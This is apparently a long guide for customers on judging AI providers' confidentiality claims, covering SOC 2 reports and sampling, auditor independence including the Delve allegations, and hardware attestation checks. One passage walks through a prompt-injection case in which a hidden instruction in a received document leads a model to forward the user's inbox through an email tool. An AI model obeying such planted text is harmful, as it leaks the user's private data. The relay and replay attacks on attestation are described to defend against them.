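The longest part of a Type II report is a table that sets out each control, the auditor's test and the result. *Cybersecurity Attestation*, a guide to a related AICPA examination, lists four ways to test a control: inquiry, observation, inspection and reperformance. If the control is a rule that engineers need approval to open stored prompts, the auditor can ask the responsible manager whether people follow it (inquiry), watch an engineer request access (observation), read the approval records (inspection), or try to open the prompts from an unapproved account (reperformance).

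Inquiry alone is weak evidence because the auditor is only passing on the company's word. The Journal of Accountancy warns that a rushed or overly automated report may rely on it too heavily. A customer can check this in ten minutes by reading the tests listed for the controls that matter and counting how many describe only what the auditor "inquired" about.

An exception is a case in which a control failed, such as an engineer getting access without approval. Exceptions often appear in reports with a clean opinion, because the auditor judged that they were minor or that another control made up for them. A customer may disagree with that judgment, as a hospital might if three former employees' accounts were removed late. Management's replies often come in a final section that the auditor did not examine, so a reply such as "we have since corrected this" is a self-report until an auditor checks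 it the next year.

Some controls have no result because they were never used. If the provider recorded no security incidents, the auditor may note that it could not test the incident procedure. Readers easily mistake this for a pass. The lack of recorded incidents may also mean that the provider is poor at noticing them.

### Excluded subcontractors and the customer's own duties

Most providers rely on subcontractors, and a SOC 2 report can leave out those companies' controls under what accountants call the carve-out method. The auditor then assumes that the subcontractor has certain controls, which the report lists, and checks only how the provider monitors the subcontractor. According to *Cybersecurity Attestation*, this check can consist of reading the subcontractor's own SOC 2 report and assessing how the provider responds to it.

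For AI services, the exclusions can cover most of what the customer cares about. A company that sells a legal assistant may send every prompt to a separate model developer, which rents its machines from a cloud operator. If the audit excludes both, the auditor can issue a clean report on the assistant without examining the machines that decrypt the prompts. The customer should ask for each excluded company's report and check that it covers the same months and service, and the right data centres. A model supplier or cloud operator that appears neither in the description nor among the exclusions is a worse problem, because nobody has accounted for it.

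The last list contains controls that the auditor assumes the customer operates. Ordinary entries include removing the accounts of employees who leave, keeping access keys secret and requiring a second factor at login. If the customer doesn't do these things, the auditor's conclusion may not hold for that customer. An entry is more worrying when it makes the customer responsible for a protection the provider advertises, such as "customers are responsible for disabling the storage of prompts". A buyer who relied on the provider's home page might never have changed that setting.

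### How much a clean sample proves

Auditors rarely check every case. They take a sample, and a small sample without failures proves less than it seems to.

Suppose a control fails in a fraction p of all cases. The chance that n randomly chosen cases contain no failure is (1 − p)^n. To get an upper bound on p, set this chance equal to a small number α and solve for p:

p = 1 − α^(1/n)

For 90% confidence, α is 0.10. With 25 cases and no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 − 0.10^(1/25), or about 8.8%. If the true rate were higher than that, a sample of 25 would contain at least one failure more than 90% of the time. With no failures in 60 cases, the bound falls to about 3.8%, and reaching 1% takes 230 cases.

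If engineers at the example provider opened stored prompts in 2,000 sessions last year, a clean sample of 25 is compatible with about 176 unapproved sessions, though there may have been none. The auditor may also have other good grounds for confidence, such as having seen the system refuse an unapproved request. But the sample alone cannot show that engineers never opened prompts without approval. If exactly one of the 2,000 sessions was unapproved, a random sample of 25 would have a 1 in 80 chance of including it.

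A SOC 2 auditor doesn't normally state such a bound, and the report often omits the sample size where the auditor found no exceptions. The Journal of Accountancy advises companies choosing an auditor to ask about scope and sampling procedures. After the audit, a provider's customers can likewise ask it how many cases the auditor tested, out of how many, and who picked them.

The last question matters because the formula assumes random selection, with every case equally likely to be picked. It also assumes that the list is complete and that the auditor will recognise a failure. These conditions mostly hold for honest mistakes, because a manager who forgets an approval doesn't know which sessions the auditor will choose.

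A deceitful provider can break all of them. It can delete the improper sessions from the list before the auditor draws the sample, so the auditor will find none whether it tests 25 sessions or 2,000. It can offer to pick "representative" examples, or write the missing approvals between the auditor's request for records and their delivery. A larger sample prevents none of this. The auditor needs an independent way to build the list, for instance by pulling the sessions directly from the storage system and comparing the count with the provider's. Brundage and colleagues propose a set of assurance levels for AI audits. Only the highest would let an auditor rule out material deception, and they consider it not yet feasible.

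Software makes it easier to test everything. The Journal of Accountancy describes tools that connect to a client's systems and collect evidence automatically, in place of dozens of screenshots. An auditor could use such a tool to compare all 2,000 sessions with the approval records, which would eliminate sampling error. The list could still be incomplete if the provider decides which systems the tool can access.

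### Why two clean reports can rest on different tests

SOC 2 auditors have no fixed list of controls like the 110 requirements to which the Pentagon's inspectors held every defence contractor. The SOC 2 criteria are broad aims, such as restricting access to information, and each company picks its own controls to meet them. The AICPA suggests "points of focus" to consider under each criterion, but a company's controls need not address every one, according to Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus*. The company and its auditor decide whether the controls together materially meet the criterion.

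Two AI providers might restrict access to customers' prompts in different ways. One might build its storage so that no employee can open a prompt unless two managers approve. Its auditor tries to get in without approval and fails. The other might have a written policy against reading prompts, train its staff on it every year, and review the list of people with access each quarter. Its auditor inspects the policy, the training records and the reviews. Both auditors could reasonably conclude that the criterion was met, and both providers could display the same logo, even though an engineer on the second provider's access list can still read prompts despite the policy.

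The differences may be wider for AI-specific risks, because SOC 2 has no common baseline for them. When the AICPA last revised the criteria documents, in 2022, it updated the points of focus but left the criteria unchanged (EY, 2022). Auditors have since fitted AI into the existing structure. Baker Tilly, for example, places the monitoring of a model's accuracy, errors and exposure to corrupt training data under processing integrity. That category is optional, so a provider can leave all of this monitoring out of its audit. In a notice for a training session, KPMG lists the question of when AI is relevant to the audited system among the open considerations.

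The AICPA has proposed new criteria as a remedy. Umesh reports that the draft, open for comment until 15 January 2027, adds points of focus on AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation, data poisoning (corrupting a model through its training data) and training data management. If approved, the criteria would apply to engagements starting on or after 31 December 2027, although auditors could adopt them earlier. Most clean reports that customers receive before 2029 may therefore still use the old criteria. The new ones should at least make it harder for an auditor to overlook these subjects, but if points of focus remain optional, two providers can still pass with different controls.

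A customer comparing two providers has to do it control by control. The customer can list the five or six controls that matter most for the purchase, look for each one in both reports, and note how the auditor tested it. Often one report will have no matching entry.

### Four errors of scope

Even a careful audit misleads a reader who applies its conclusion to more than the auditor examined. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, which means drawing a conclusion about the whole from a part or a simplified version. They argue that auditors should examine the whole organisation, because risk arises from how digital systems, computing hardware and governance interact. Readers can look for four forms of the error in an AI provider's documents.

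An audit may cover only a provider's most secure system. A provider might submit its business interface, where few employees can reach stored prompts, and leave out a free chat app whose conversations the whole support team can open. AIUC-1 has a similar risk because the provider chooses which agent to certify. The Cloud Security Alliance writes that companies with several agents typically start with those that pose the highest risk. That is the right order, but a customer should check whether the provider followed it. Asking for a list of excluded products is usually quicker than working it out from the report's description of the scope.

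A provider's configuration may change after the audit. Suppose the auditor confirms in February that the servers do not log prompts. In April an engineer turns on detailed logging to trace a crash and forgets to turn it off. The February finding, though correct at the time, is now misleading. Brundage and colleagues propose that each finding list the assumptions it depends on and expire automatically when one of them stops being true. SOC 2 reports don't work this way, but a customer can get some of the same protection by contract, for example by requiring notice before the provider starts storing prompts or changes its cloud operator.

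Components that are safe separately can be unsafe together. For example, one assessor finds that a document-summarising model handles documents properly, and another confirms that an email tool sends messages only when the user's assistant tells it to. The provider then combines the two. A stranger sends the user a document with a hidden instruction to forward the contents of the inbox, and the model passes the instruction to the email tool. Both assessments were accurate, but nobody tested the path from an incoming document to an outgoing message. A customer who buys the combined product needs evidence from a test of that product as a whole.

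A provider can secure its product but leave internal systems exposed. Its public interface may have strict access controls while a research team keeps a copy of last month's prompts on a shared cluster to evaluate the next model. An intruder or a curious employee would go to the cluster. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues want audits to include internal use of AI and general information security, and they point out that a model can cause harm without reaching the public. The customer can ask the provider to name every place where prompt text is copied, then check that the audit report's system description includes each one.

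### Staff access and incidents at the example provider

The example claim covers staff at the provider and at its cloud operator during 2027. Sub-claim (d) is that staff access and incident handling follow the stated policy.

Suppose that in January 2028 the provider sends a SOC 2 Type II report with a clean opinion on security and confidentiality. The report covers 1 October 2026 to 30 September 2027, which includes nine months of the year in the claim. For October to December, the customer has a bridge letter and should plan to ask for the next report.

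The system description covers the main programming interface and the store that keeps prompts for thirty days, but not the tool that staff use to read prompts flagged as abusive. Since the stated policy lets some employees read flagged prompts, the policy is most likely to fail there, and the customer should ask whether the auditor examined that tool. If not, the clean opinion covers only the parts of the system where a failure is less likely.

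The auditor inspected 25 of the year's 2,000 access sessions and found that one lacked an approval. That failure raises the 90% upper bound on the failure rate from 8.8% to about 14.7%, or 294 sessions. Management replies that the engineer had oral permission during an outage. That may well be true, but the auditor didn't examine the section containing the reply. The customer should ask what the engineer opened and whether the provider has since checked the other 1,975 sessions, which a script could do in an afternoon. The report gives no result for the incident procedure because the provider recorded no incidents.

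The report also excludes the cloud operator, but the claim mentions the operator's employees. The customer therefore needs the operator's own report, covering the same months and the right data centres, before drawing any conclusions about those employees. The customer is also responsible for replacing access keys when staff leave. Otherwise, a former employee with an old key might be able to retrieve stored answers without the provider breaking any rule.

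The customer can therefore conclude much less than the logo suggests. Between October 2026 and September 2027, the provider's approval rule for opening stored prompts held in 24 of 25 inspected sessions. The customer has no evidence yet on flagged prompts, incident handling or the cloud operator's staff. The finding also depends on the auditor having drawn the sample independently and competently, and on the report being genuine.

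## Check whether the auditor is independent and competent

A customer who accepts a clean audit report is trusting the firm that signed it, often one they have never heard of. In March 2026 an anonymous author accused Delve, a startup that prepares companies for SOC 2 and similar audits, of producing hundreds of reports whose conclusions were not based on any actual auditing. Delve denies this. Its clients included AI companies such as Lovable, so the disputed reports are the kind an AI provider might send a customer.

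### The allegations against Delve

Delve sells software that gathers evidence of a company's security controls, and promises to have clients ready in days. Two MIT dropouts founded it in 2023, and it soon reached a valuation of $300 million, according to *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026), an article in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech. In December 2025, a spreadsheet with links to clients' draft audit reports leaked. In *Delve*, the anonymous writer DeepDelver (2026) analysed the files with people from other client companies.

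DeepDelver searched the 494 SOC 2 reports in the leak for particular sentences and found one, about software that scans employees' devices, in 493 of them. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) describes this as nearly identical boilerplate, and the 493 figure became the best-known part of the story. By itself it is fairly weak evidence, because companies that start from the same template will share sentences even if an auditor then tests each company properly.

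Shared test results are harder to explain. Of the 494 reports, 259 were Type II, so each should record an auditor's own tests. DeepDelver found the same test procedures and conclusions in all 259. Every one states that the auditor could not test the incident procedure because "there no security incidents reported", with the same word missing. Every one also states that no customer had left and no key employee's role had changed significantly. It would be remarkable if that were true of 259 reports, each covering about three months.

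The most serious allegation is that some drafts already contained the auditor's tests, results and final opinion while the spaces for the client to describe its company and sign were still blank. One file, apparently left over from a trial of the software, contained an auditor's report for a company named "g". DeepDelver concludes that Delve wrote the conclusions and that audit firms merely signed them. According to DeepDelver, the signed reports that clients published matched the drafts except for the signature.

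One client, a subsidiary of a listed company, had replaced the standard description of its systems with its own detailed one. According to that description, the audit covered all five SOC 2 categories, but DeepDelver found only security controls in the table of tests. A customer could have caught this mismatch without any leak by comparing the two parts of the report.

### Delve's answer and what happened next

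Delve published a denial within days. According to Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims*, independent licensed auditors test the controls and issue the final reports, and clients can bring their own auditor or pick one from Delve's network. The company also says its templates come from auditors and that reports written to a common standard are bound to overlap.

This is a reasonable answer to the point about shared sentences, but it doesn't explain why the test results were the same. In its account, Delve also says that the client receives a draft report before the auditors test the controls, but doesn't explain why a draft at that stage would contain results.

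The company's next statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, was more apologetic. In it, Kaushik, the chief executive, wrote that Delve had grown quickly and fallen short of its own standard. He said it was removing audit firms from its network, offering free repeat audits to all active clients, and halting any automation that interacts with audit work. He also described the posts as a smear campaign by an attacker who had bought the service under false pretences and copied Delve's audit tracking spreadsheet. An attacker may have stolen the spreadsheet, but DeepDelver may still be right about what it shows. By calling it stolen, Delve effectively confirmed that it was real, though not that every linked report was complete and unaltered.

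Y Combinator, the startup investor that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory, which one of the founders publicly described as "parting ways", The Tech reports. Lovable, Wispr Flow and 11x announced that they were moving to rival platforms, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. No court, regulator or professional body appears to have ruled on the allegations, so the fraud remains unproven. In Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, a lawyer at the firm Jackson Lewis suspects that practices like those alleged are not the norm but concedes that there is no way to tell.

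A customer who holds a report that came through Delve can ask whether the provider took up the free repeat audit, and who carried it out, without having to settle the question.

### The company under audit usually picks and pays the auditor

Even if every allegation against Delve were false, it would be worrying that an AI provider normally chooses its auditor, negotiates the fee and decides whether to hire the same firm next year. The customers who rely on the report have no say. An auditor may lose the provider to a more lenient competitor if it reports an embarrassing failure, and will probably face no consequences if it overlooks one. This can lead an auditor to accept a weak explanation or stop testing a little early, even if nobody offers a bribe.

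Compliance platforms can make the problem worse. The Journal of Accountancy describes software vendors that build networks of accounting firms, often small ones, and refer clients to them. A firm that is strict with one client could lose future referrals, and the platform has often promised the clients it refers a quick result.

A very low price can also be a warning. DeepDelver reports that Delve first quoted $15,000 for SOC 2, then dropped to $6,000 and added an ISO 27001 certification and a 200-hour penetration test. Even if the entire $6,000 went to the penetration test, that would be only $30 an hour, with nothing left for either audit.

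Some audit firms have bought shares in the platforms that set up their clients' controls, according to RISCPoint's *The SOC 2 Industry Is Facing an Arthur Andersen Moment* (2026). RISCPoint executive Jake Nix argues that under the accountants' code of conduct, neither disclosure nor internal separation can resolve the resulting conflict of interest. RISCPoint is a compliance firm with an interest in the matter, and its press release doesn't name the audit firms.

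### The experiment in Gujarat

Economists have tested whether auditors report differently when the company they audit no longer picks and pays them. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Gujarat already required heavily polluting factories to have a yearly audit by an outside auditor the regulator had approved. Each factory chose and paid its auditor, much as an AI provider does.

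The researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 factories to new rules for two years and left the other 240 as they were. Under the new rules, factories no longer picked their auditors, who were assigned at random. A central fund paid each auditor a fixed fee, so auditors earned nothing extra by pleasing the factory. Soon after the audits, technicians repeated the measurements at a random sample of the factories, which is called a back-check. In the second year, auditors whose readings agreed better with the back-checks earned more.

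Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in their smoke. Back-checks put the true figure at 59%. The false readings tended to fall just below the legal limit, a pattern that carelessness doesn't easily explain. Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant. The factories responded by cutting their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations.

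All the auditors in the old system had the regulator's approval, so approval alone was not enough to keep them honest. The researchers changed assignment, pay and back-checks together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. An AI provider that lets someone else choose its auditor, but still pays the auditor directly and allows no back-checks, should not expect the same improvement.

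### How far this applies to AI security audits

The experiment is good evidence that an auditor's incentives can corrupt its findings, and that changing those incentives can help a great deal. I expect the effect to run in the same direction in security audits, since accountants who want repeat business are in much the same position as the auditors in Gujarat.

The size of the effect is another matter. Nothing in the experiment justifies an estimate of how many clean SOC 2 reports are wrong.

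Security is also harder to check twice. A technician can measure the same chimney's emissions a week later and compare the two numbers, but whether a company "adequately restricts access" is partly a judgement, so two honest auditors may disagree. Back-checks would work best on the parts of an audit that leave records. For example, a second auditor could draw a new sample of 25 from the example provider's 2,000 access sessions and check that each has a recorded approval.

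Competence also matters more in AI audits than in factory audits. Measuring smoke is routine, but few firms know how to examine a large AI computing cluster, so random assignment could give a provider an auditor that doesn't understand the system. The factories also faced a regulator with legal powers over them. An AI provider with a bad report may only lose sales, so honest audits are less certain to improve security.

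### Checks on the auditor, in order

The quickest checks come first, because a failure there can save the customer the rest of the work.

The customer should first check that the auditor is licensed. For SOC 2 reports, US state boards of accountancy keep registers of licensed accounting firms. To catch a forgery that a close reading might miss, the customer should then write to the firm, using contact details from a source other than the report, and ask whether it issued this report for this period.

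For an ISO certificate, the equivalent is accreditation, in which a national body, such as UKAS in Britain, assesses the certification body that issues the certificate. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems under ISO/IEC 42001, including what their auditors must know about AI. It builds on a general standard that forbids certification bodies to sell management-system consulting to the companies they certify. An unaccredited body can issue a certificate that looks just as good. Accreditation shows that a body has suitable staff and procedures, but it can't show that the body used them well in a particular audit.

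A customer can ask who appointed the auditor and who paid. Nearly every provider will answer that it did both, and a customer who rejected all such audits would have almost none left. It is still better if an independent committee of the board appointed the auditor, the fee was fixed in advance, and no compliance platform referred the firm. A large customer may be able to negotiate the right to send its own auditor.

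The auditor's other business with the provider may matter more than the audit fee. A firm that earns $40,000 from the audit and $600,000 from consulting for the same provider has a lot to lose if its findings displease the provider. Shareholdings and referral payments can create similar conflicts. Some auditors also have a financial reason to be strict. AIUC earns money by certifying AI agents but, as an insurer, stands to lose money if an agent it covers causes damage.

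An auditor's independence also depends on who designed the controls and who wrote the tests. A firm that drafted the provider's access policy is unlikely to find it inadequate. If a platform supplied the controls, the auditor should be able to explain which tests it designed for this provider and why. A customer who holds several reports from the same audit firm can compare the test results. Similar controls are normal, but identical results for companies with different systems deserve an explanation.

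The auditor also needs enough access and time. The customer should ask which systems the auditor accessed, which staff it interviewed, and whether it took records directly from the source. The hours spent on the audit are also useful evidence. The AICPA's *Reviewer Alert* (2026) lists engagement hours on SOC 2 work as a risk factor for reviewers of audit firms to consider.

An honest auditor is of little use to customers if the provider can withhold its findings. A SOC 2 report goes to the provider, which decides who may see it, so the provider can hide a bad opinion and try another firm. Customers should ask whether the provider has changed auditors recently, why, and whether it received any report in the last three years that it isn't sharing. A contract that lets the auditor publish its findings, or at least tell customers that it has withdrawn an opinion, gives much stronger assurance.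 Trail of Bits published the flaws it found in WhatsApp's service, which is some evidence that the firm was free to look for them.

### Who oversees the auditors

Finally, a customer can check whether anyone inspects the auditor's work. American accounting firms undergo peer review, in which another firm examines how they do their audits. Delaware, for example, requires a review every three years before it renews a firm's licence, according to the Delaware Division of Professional Regulation's *Peer Review Program Information*. Reviewers read working papers and interview staff, and the AICPA requires them to include SOC 2 work if the firm does any. A customer can ask for the firm's latest peer review report.

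Peer review has some of the weaknesses it is supposed to correct. The firm under review usually picks and pays its reviewer, and a high-volume firm can sign many reports in the three years between reviews. According to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, the AICPA's Peer Review Board has been watching firms that produce SOC 2 reports in bulk through outside platforms. Its concerns include identical reports, sample sizes and tests. The AICPA is also considering a SOC Quality Center, which would give participating firms a badge. The badge's value would depend on whether anyone repeats some of the firms' tests.

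Financial auditors face stronger oversight. After the accounting firm Arthur Andersen failed to stop the fraud at Enron, Congress created a public board in 2002 to inspect the auditors of listed companies. The board can examine these auditors' files and penalise them, and the auditors cannot choose a friendlier inspector. It doesn't oversee SOC 2 work. Some proposals would create a similar body to audit AI auditors, and the back-checks in Gujarat are a good argument for doing so. The main practical difficulty would be finding inspectors, who would need the same scarce skills as the auditors and the providers' own security teams.

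### The example provider's auditor

Suppose the customer runs these checks on the example provider's SOC 2 report. The accounting firm is on the state register and confirms by email that it issued the report. A compliance platform referred the provider to the firm. According to its website, the firm has 12 examiners and issues 900 reports a year. If each examiner works 1,800 hours a year, they have 21,600 hours in total, or 24 hours per report. Three working days is very little time to plan an audit, test dozens of controls and write up the results.

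One point in the auditor's favour is that it found and reported an access session that had no approval. A firm that signed whatever it received would probably not have done so.

The customer then asks who picked the 25 sessions, and learns that the provider's security manager sent them. This weakens the report more than the 24 hours did, because the calculation that put the failure rate below about 14.7% assumed a random sample. The report still shows that at least one session lacked approval, but it can't support any estimate for the other 1,975. The customer should ask the auditor to draw a new sample directly from the storage system. If the provider refuses, its statement about staff access is little more reliable than a self-report.

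### The White House Accord

The same checks apply to the auditors that the largest American AI companies are about to hire under a new agreement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the accord's four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The accord is legally voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the approach as corporate self-policing.

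According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the White House announced on 3 December that the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 to monitor model safety, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. They will also aim to have the board committees meet by the end of January to review compliance. The announcement did not name any auditors or define who qualifies as one.

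| Check | What the signatories have agreed | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Licence or accreditation | An "auditor or evaluator" | Any qualification |
| Appointment and pay | Each company hires its own | Who in the company chooses, and on what terms |
| Other business | The auditor is "independent" | What independence rules out |
| Design of the controls | An internal team checks the controls | Whether the auditor may have advised on them |
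| Access | The auditor assesses whether the controls work | Which systems, records and staff it can see |
| Bad findings | The board committee receives the auditor's reports | Whether the public or customers see them |
| Oversight of the auditor | The board committee oversees the company's controls | Whether anyone outside the company inspects the auditor |

An audit that reports to the board committee is better than one that reports only to the managers under examination, but each company decides most of the rest. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord neither creates a common government-appointed auditor nor prescribes a testing method, and that the companies will meet to work out standards themselves. The companies may therefore write the standards as well as choose and pay the people who check them. The deadlines also allow a company to hire its auditor a month before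 it has settled the minimum standards.

Closing these gaps will require expert advice, and many of the experts work for firms that sell audits. They have good reason to criticise a vague definition, but they also stand to gain from a strict one that their own firms meet, so their proposals deserve the same scrutiny for financial interests as their audit reports.

For a customer worried about the confidentiality of its prompts, what these audits cover matters as much as whether they are independent. The accord covers what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems. An excellent auditor could confirm all of that without checking whether an engineer can open a customer's stored conversations. When a signatory announces its auditor, the customer should ask whether the audit also covers the confidentiality of customer data. If it doesn't,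 the customer will need a separate audit for that.

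## Verify a hardware attestation step by step

A customer can check a hardware attestation at every connection without waiting for an auditor. Software compares a signed report from the provider's machine with the values the customer expects. The check protects the prompt only if the software makes every comparison, and several services on the market in 2026 left one out.

### The chips that sign the evidence

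Running a large model takes two kinds of chip. A central processor (CPU) runs the program that receives the prompts, and graphics processors (GPUs) do the model's arithmetic. Both work on readable data, so the customer needs evidence about both.

The main CPU technologies are Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP. Each protects a whole virtual machine, called a confidential VM. The CPU encrypts the VM's memory with keys that it manages itself, so a hypervisor that copies the memory gets only ciphertext. A confidential VM can run existing software unchanged, whereas Intel's older SGX technology protects a single program, which developers often had to rewrite first.

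*PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how an Intel chip produces its evidence. While the host creates the VM, an Intel component called the TDX module measures what the host loads into the VM. The software inside the VM can later request a report, which contains the measurements of the VM and of the TDX module, plus a data field that the software fills in itself. The CPU adds a code that only the same machine can verify. The untrusted host then carries the report to the quoting enclave, a separate protected program on that machine. The enclave checks the code, which would be invalid if the host had changed the report, and signs the contents with a key that traces back to Intel, so that anyone can verify them.

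NVIDIA's GPUs have a confidential mode. According to Prem, a company that sells attested inference, the hardware in this mode blocks the host from reaching the GPU's memory and encrypts data sent between the CPU and GPU. NVIDIA's newer Blackwell GPUs can also encrypt the links between GPUs, which Meta lists as unencrypted in its own system. The CPU's report doesn't cover the GPU, so the GPU signs a separate one. Without the GPU's report, the software in the VM cannot verify whether the host has attached a protected GPU or an ordinary one.

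### The checks in order

In this pseudocode, "require" means that the client stops and sends nothing if the condition is false.

```
nonce = new_random_number()
cpu, gpu, public_key = service.get_evidence(nonce)

require cpu.nonce == nonce and gpu.nonce == nonce
require cpu.signature traces back to Intel or AMD
require cpu.firmware_version >= minimum_version
require cpu.debug_mode == off
require cpu.measurement in approved_measurements
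require gpu.signature traces back to NVIDIA
require gpu.confidential_mode == on and gpu.debug_mode == off
require gpu.measurement matches NVIDIA's reference values
require cpu.key_hash == hash(public_key)

send(encrypt(prompt, public_key))
```

The nonce is a random number that the client has never used before. Both reports must contain it, so the chips must have signed them after the client sent its request. Without a nonce, an attacker can replay an old report. For example, a technician who extracts a machine's encryption key can pair it with a report recorded around the same time and impersonate the machine for years, even after the provider scraps it.

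Next, the client follows the CPU's signature through a chain of certificates to Intel or AMD. A client that skips this step will accept a report forged on any computer. *Is private inference real yet?*, a public registry that tests attested AI services every day, noted in May 2026 that a verifier published by the company Phala had a similar flaw, because it read results from NVIDIA and Intel without checking their signatures. The registry used the same verifier, so its own results had this weakness too.

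The firmware version shows whether the machine has the manufacturer's security fixes. If the client ignores it, an administrator can run old firmware and exploit a published flaw in it to read the VM's memory. Choosing the minimum version takes some judgement. According to Cohere's *Verifying Your Deployment*, outdated Intel firmware triggers a warning but not a failure, because the known flaws may not matter for every use. A hospital might want a stricter rule.

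Debug mode lets engineers look inside a VM while they develop its software. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* lists disabling debugging tools among the basic guarantees of a TEE. If the client doesn't check that debug mode is off, the host can start the approved software on a genuine chip with debugging on and read every prompt, even though the signature and measurement are correct.

If the client doesn't check the measurement, the provider can run any program in the TEE, including one that copies each prompt to a disk. Prem is franker than most providers about what its attestation leaves out. It warns customers that its CPU verifier does not yet compare measurements with an approved release, and that its default policy contains no approved images. Customers can confirm that they have reached a genuine, recently checked TEE, but they have to supply their own expected values to learn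 which program it is running.

Without the GPU checks, the provider can run the model on a GPU in ordinary mode, where the host can read the prompts. Prem points out that even a complete set of GPU reports doesn't prove that those GPUs served the request. The customer relies on the program in the VM to refuse any GPU that fails the checks, so a reviewer should look for that refusal in the source code.

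The client has to finish verifying the machine before sending the prompt. Cohere attaches an attestation certificate to every answer, which is useful for record-keeping. But a client that checked only this certificate would discover a bad machine after sending it the prompt.

### Why the encryption key must belong to the machine

The comparison of the key is the easiest to overlook, because a client can skip it and still see a valid certificate, a valid attestation and a correct answer. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyses the attack this allows, which it calls an endpoint-substitution relay.

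The attacker needs a stolen copy of the service's web certificate and a way to redirect the customer's traffic. The customer's client connects to the attacker's server and asks for an attestation. The server forwards the request to the provider's genuine machine and returns that machine's report, which contains the right nonce. The client accepts the report and sends the prompt to the attacker. The attacker reads the prompt, passes it on to the genuine machine and returns the real answer, so the customer sees no sign that anything went wrong.

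To prevent this, the confidential VM creates its own key pair when it starts. It keeps the private key in its protected memory and puts a hash of the public key in the report's data field. The attacker can still forward the report, but cannot decrypt a prompt that the client encrypts to that key. In the design from *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026), two parties separately check the public key against the hash in the report, each on its own connection. The owner of a private add-on to a model checks before releasing the add-on's decryption key, and the customer checks before sending a prompt.

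Gu and colleagues show two ways to bypass a careless version of this defence. Some systems put the long-lived certificate key that identifies the service on the web in the report. Anyone who steals that key can set up a receiver on an ordinary computer and present the genuine report. Gu and colleagues' own system avoids this by attesting a key that exists only for the current connection, and it holds back the client's outgoing traffic until the check succeeds.

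The attacker's other option is to rent a confidential VM. That VM has a genuine chip, current firmware and its own key in the report, so a client that accepts any up-to-date TEE will accept it. The client can detect it only by checking the measurement. According to *Is private inference real yet?*, the gateway of the inference service NEAR AI had no list of approved software in May 2026, so any up-to-date Intel TDX machine could pass as one of its model servers. An open-source client, hermes-agent, fixed this for its users by keeping its own list.

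### Cohere's two ways of appraising the evidence

The customer can make these comparisons itself or leave most of them to a verification service. The Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, defines a model for each. In the background-check model, the client obtains the raw evidence and checks it. In the passport model, the machine sends its evidence to a verification service, which returns a signed token that the machine presents to clients.

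According to Cohere's *Remote Attestation*, the company's confidential inference product uses one of the two attestation models, depending on the CPU in Cohere's machine. In either case, the customer runs a proxy on its own computers. This small program checks the evidence and encrypts the prompts.

For AMD machines, the proxy uses the background-check model. It sends a nonce, receives the raw CPU report and checks it against AMD's certificates. It sends the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service, which compares it with NVIDIA's signed reference values. The proxy then applies a policy file that lists the approved measurements and settings. NVIDIA is the only outside verifier the customer has to trust.

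For Intel machines, the proxy uses the passport model. The confidential VM sends its CPU and GPU evidence to Intel Trust Authority, Intel's verification service. Intel (2026) lists NVIDIA's H100 and B200 as supported GPUs. The service sends its own nonce to the machine, compares the evidence with the policy that Cohere registered, and signs a token if everything matches. The proxy checks Intel's signature, the policy, the expiry time and the encryption key, but does not send the machine a nonce. Tokens expire after a few minutes, which limits how long an attacker could replay one.

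The passport model gives the customer a record signed by an outside party and leaves the client less to do. Its drawback is that Intel both certifies the chip and evaluates its reports. TDX customers already have to trust Intel's hardware, so the added risk is in how Intel runs the online service that evaluates the reports. For customers worried about a rogue employee there, Intel can supply proof that the parts of the service that issued a token ran unmodified inside SGX enclaves, though that proof also depends on Intel's keys.

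These documents answer the question Kerner left open. The proxy verifies attestation in every session before it sends any data. NVIDIA describes the attestation handshake as typically a one-time event at start-up. A start-up check is enough to decide whether a new machine may receive a model's decryption key, but a customer who connects weeks later needs a newer result.

Cohere's web app also displays a green shield beside each confidential model, but Cohere tells customers not to rely on it because nothing connects the display to their own traffic. The proxy also deserves some scrutiny. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) includes the client's verifier in the code that must be correct for the guarantee to hold, and Cohere supplies that verifier. A cautious customer could have someone review the proxy's code or write a second verifier.

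### From a measurement to source code somebody has read

A matching measurement tells customers little until they know what software it stands for.

The chip records the software in stages. On Intel machines, one register holds the measurement of the VM's initial firmware, and four more cover the firmware's settings, the operating system and the AI workload. On Cohere's AMD machines, the boot options contain a single hash of the whole system disk, and the chip's evidence covers those options. The system checks each disk block against this hash when reading it and would reject a block with even one altered byte.

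To find out what Cohere's expected values stand for, a customer would download the source code of a release, compile it, calculate the measurements it should produce and compare them with Cohere's policy. This works only if the build is reproducible. Cohere says that it is and that the code is open source, but Kerner reported in September 2026 that opening the full serving stack was still a plan. Cohere may have opened it since, which a customer can check by attempting the build. Until someone outside the company succeeds, customers must trust Cohere about what the measurements mean, because Cohere writes both the software and the list of approved values.

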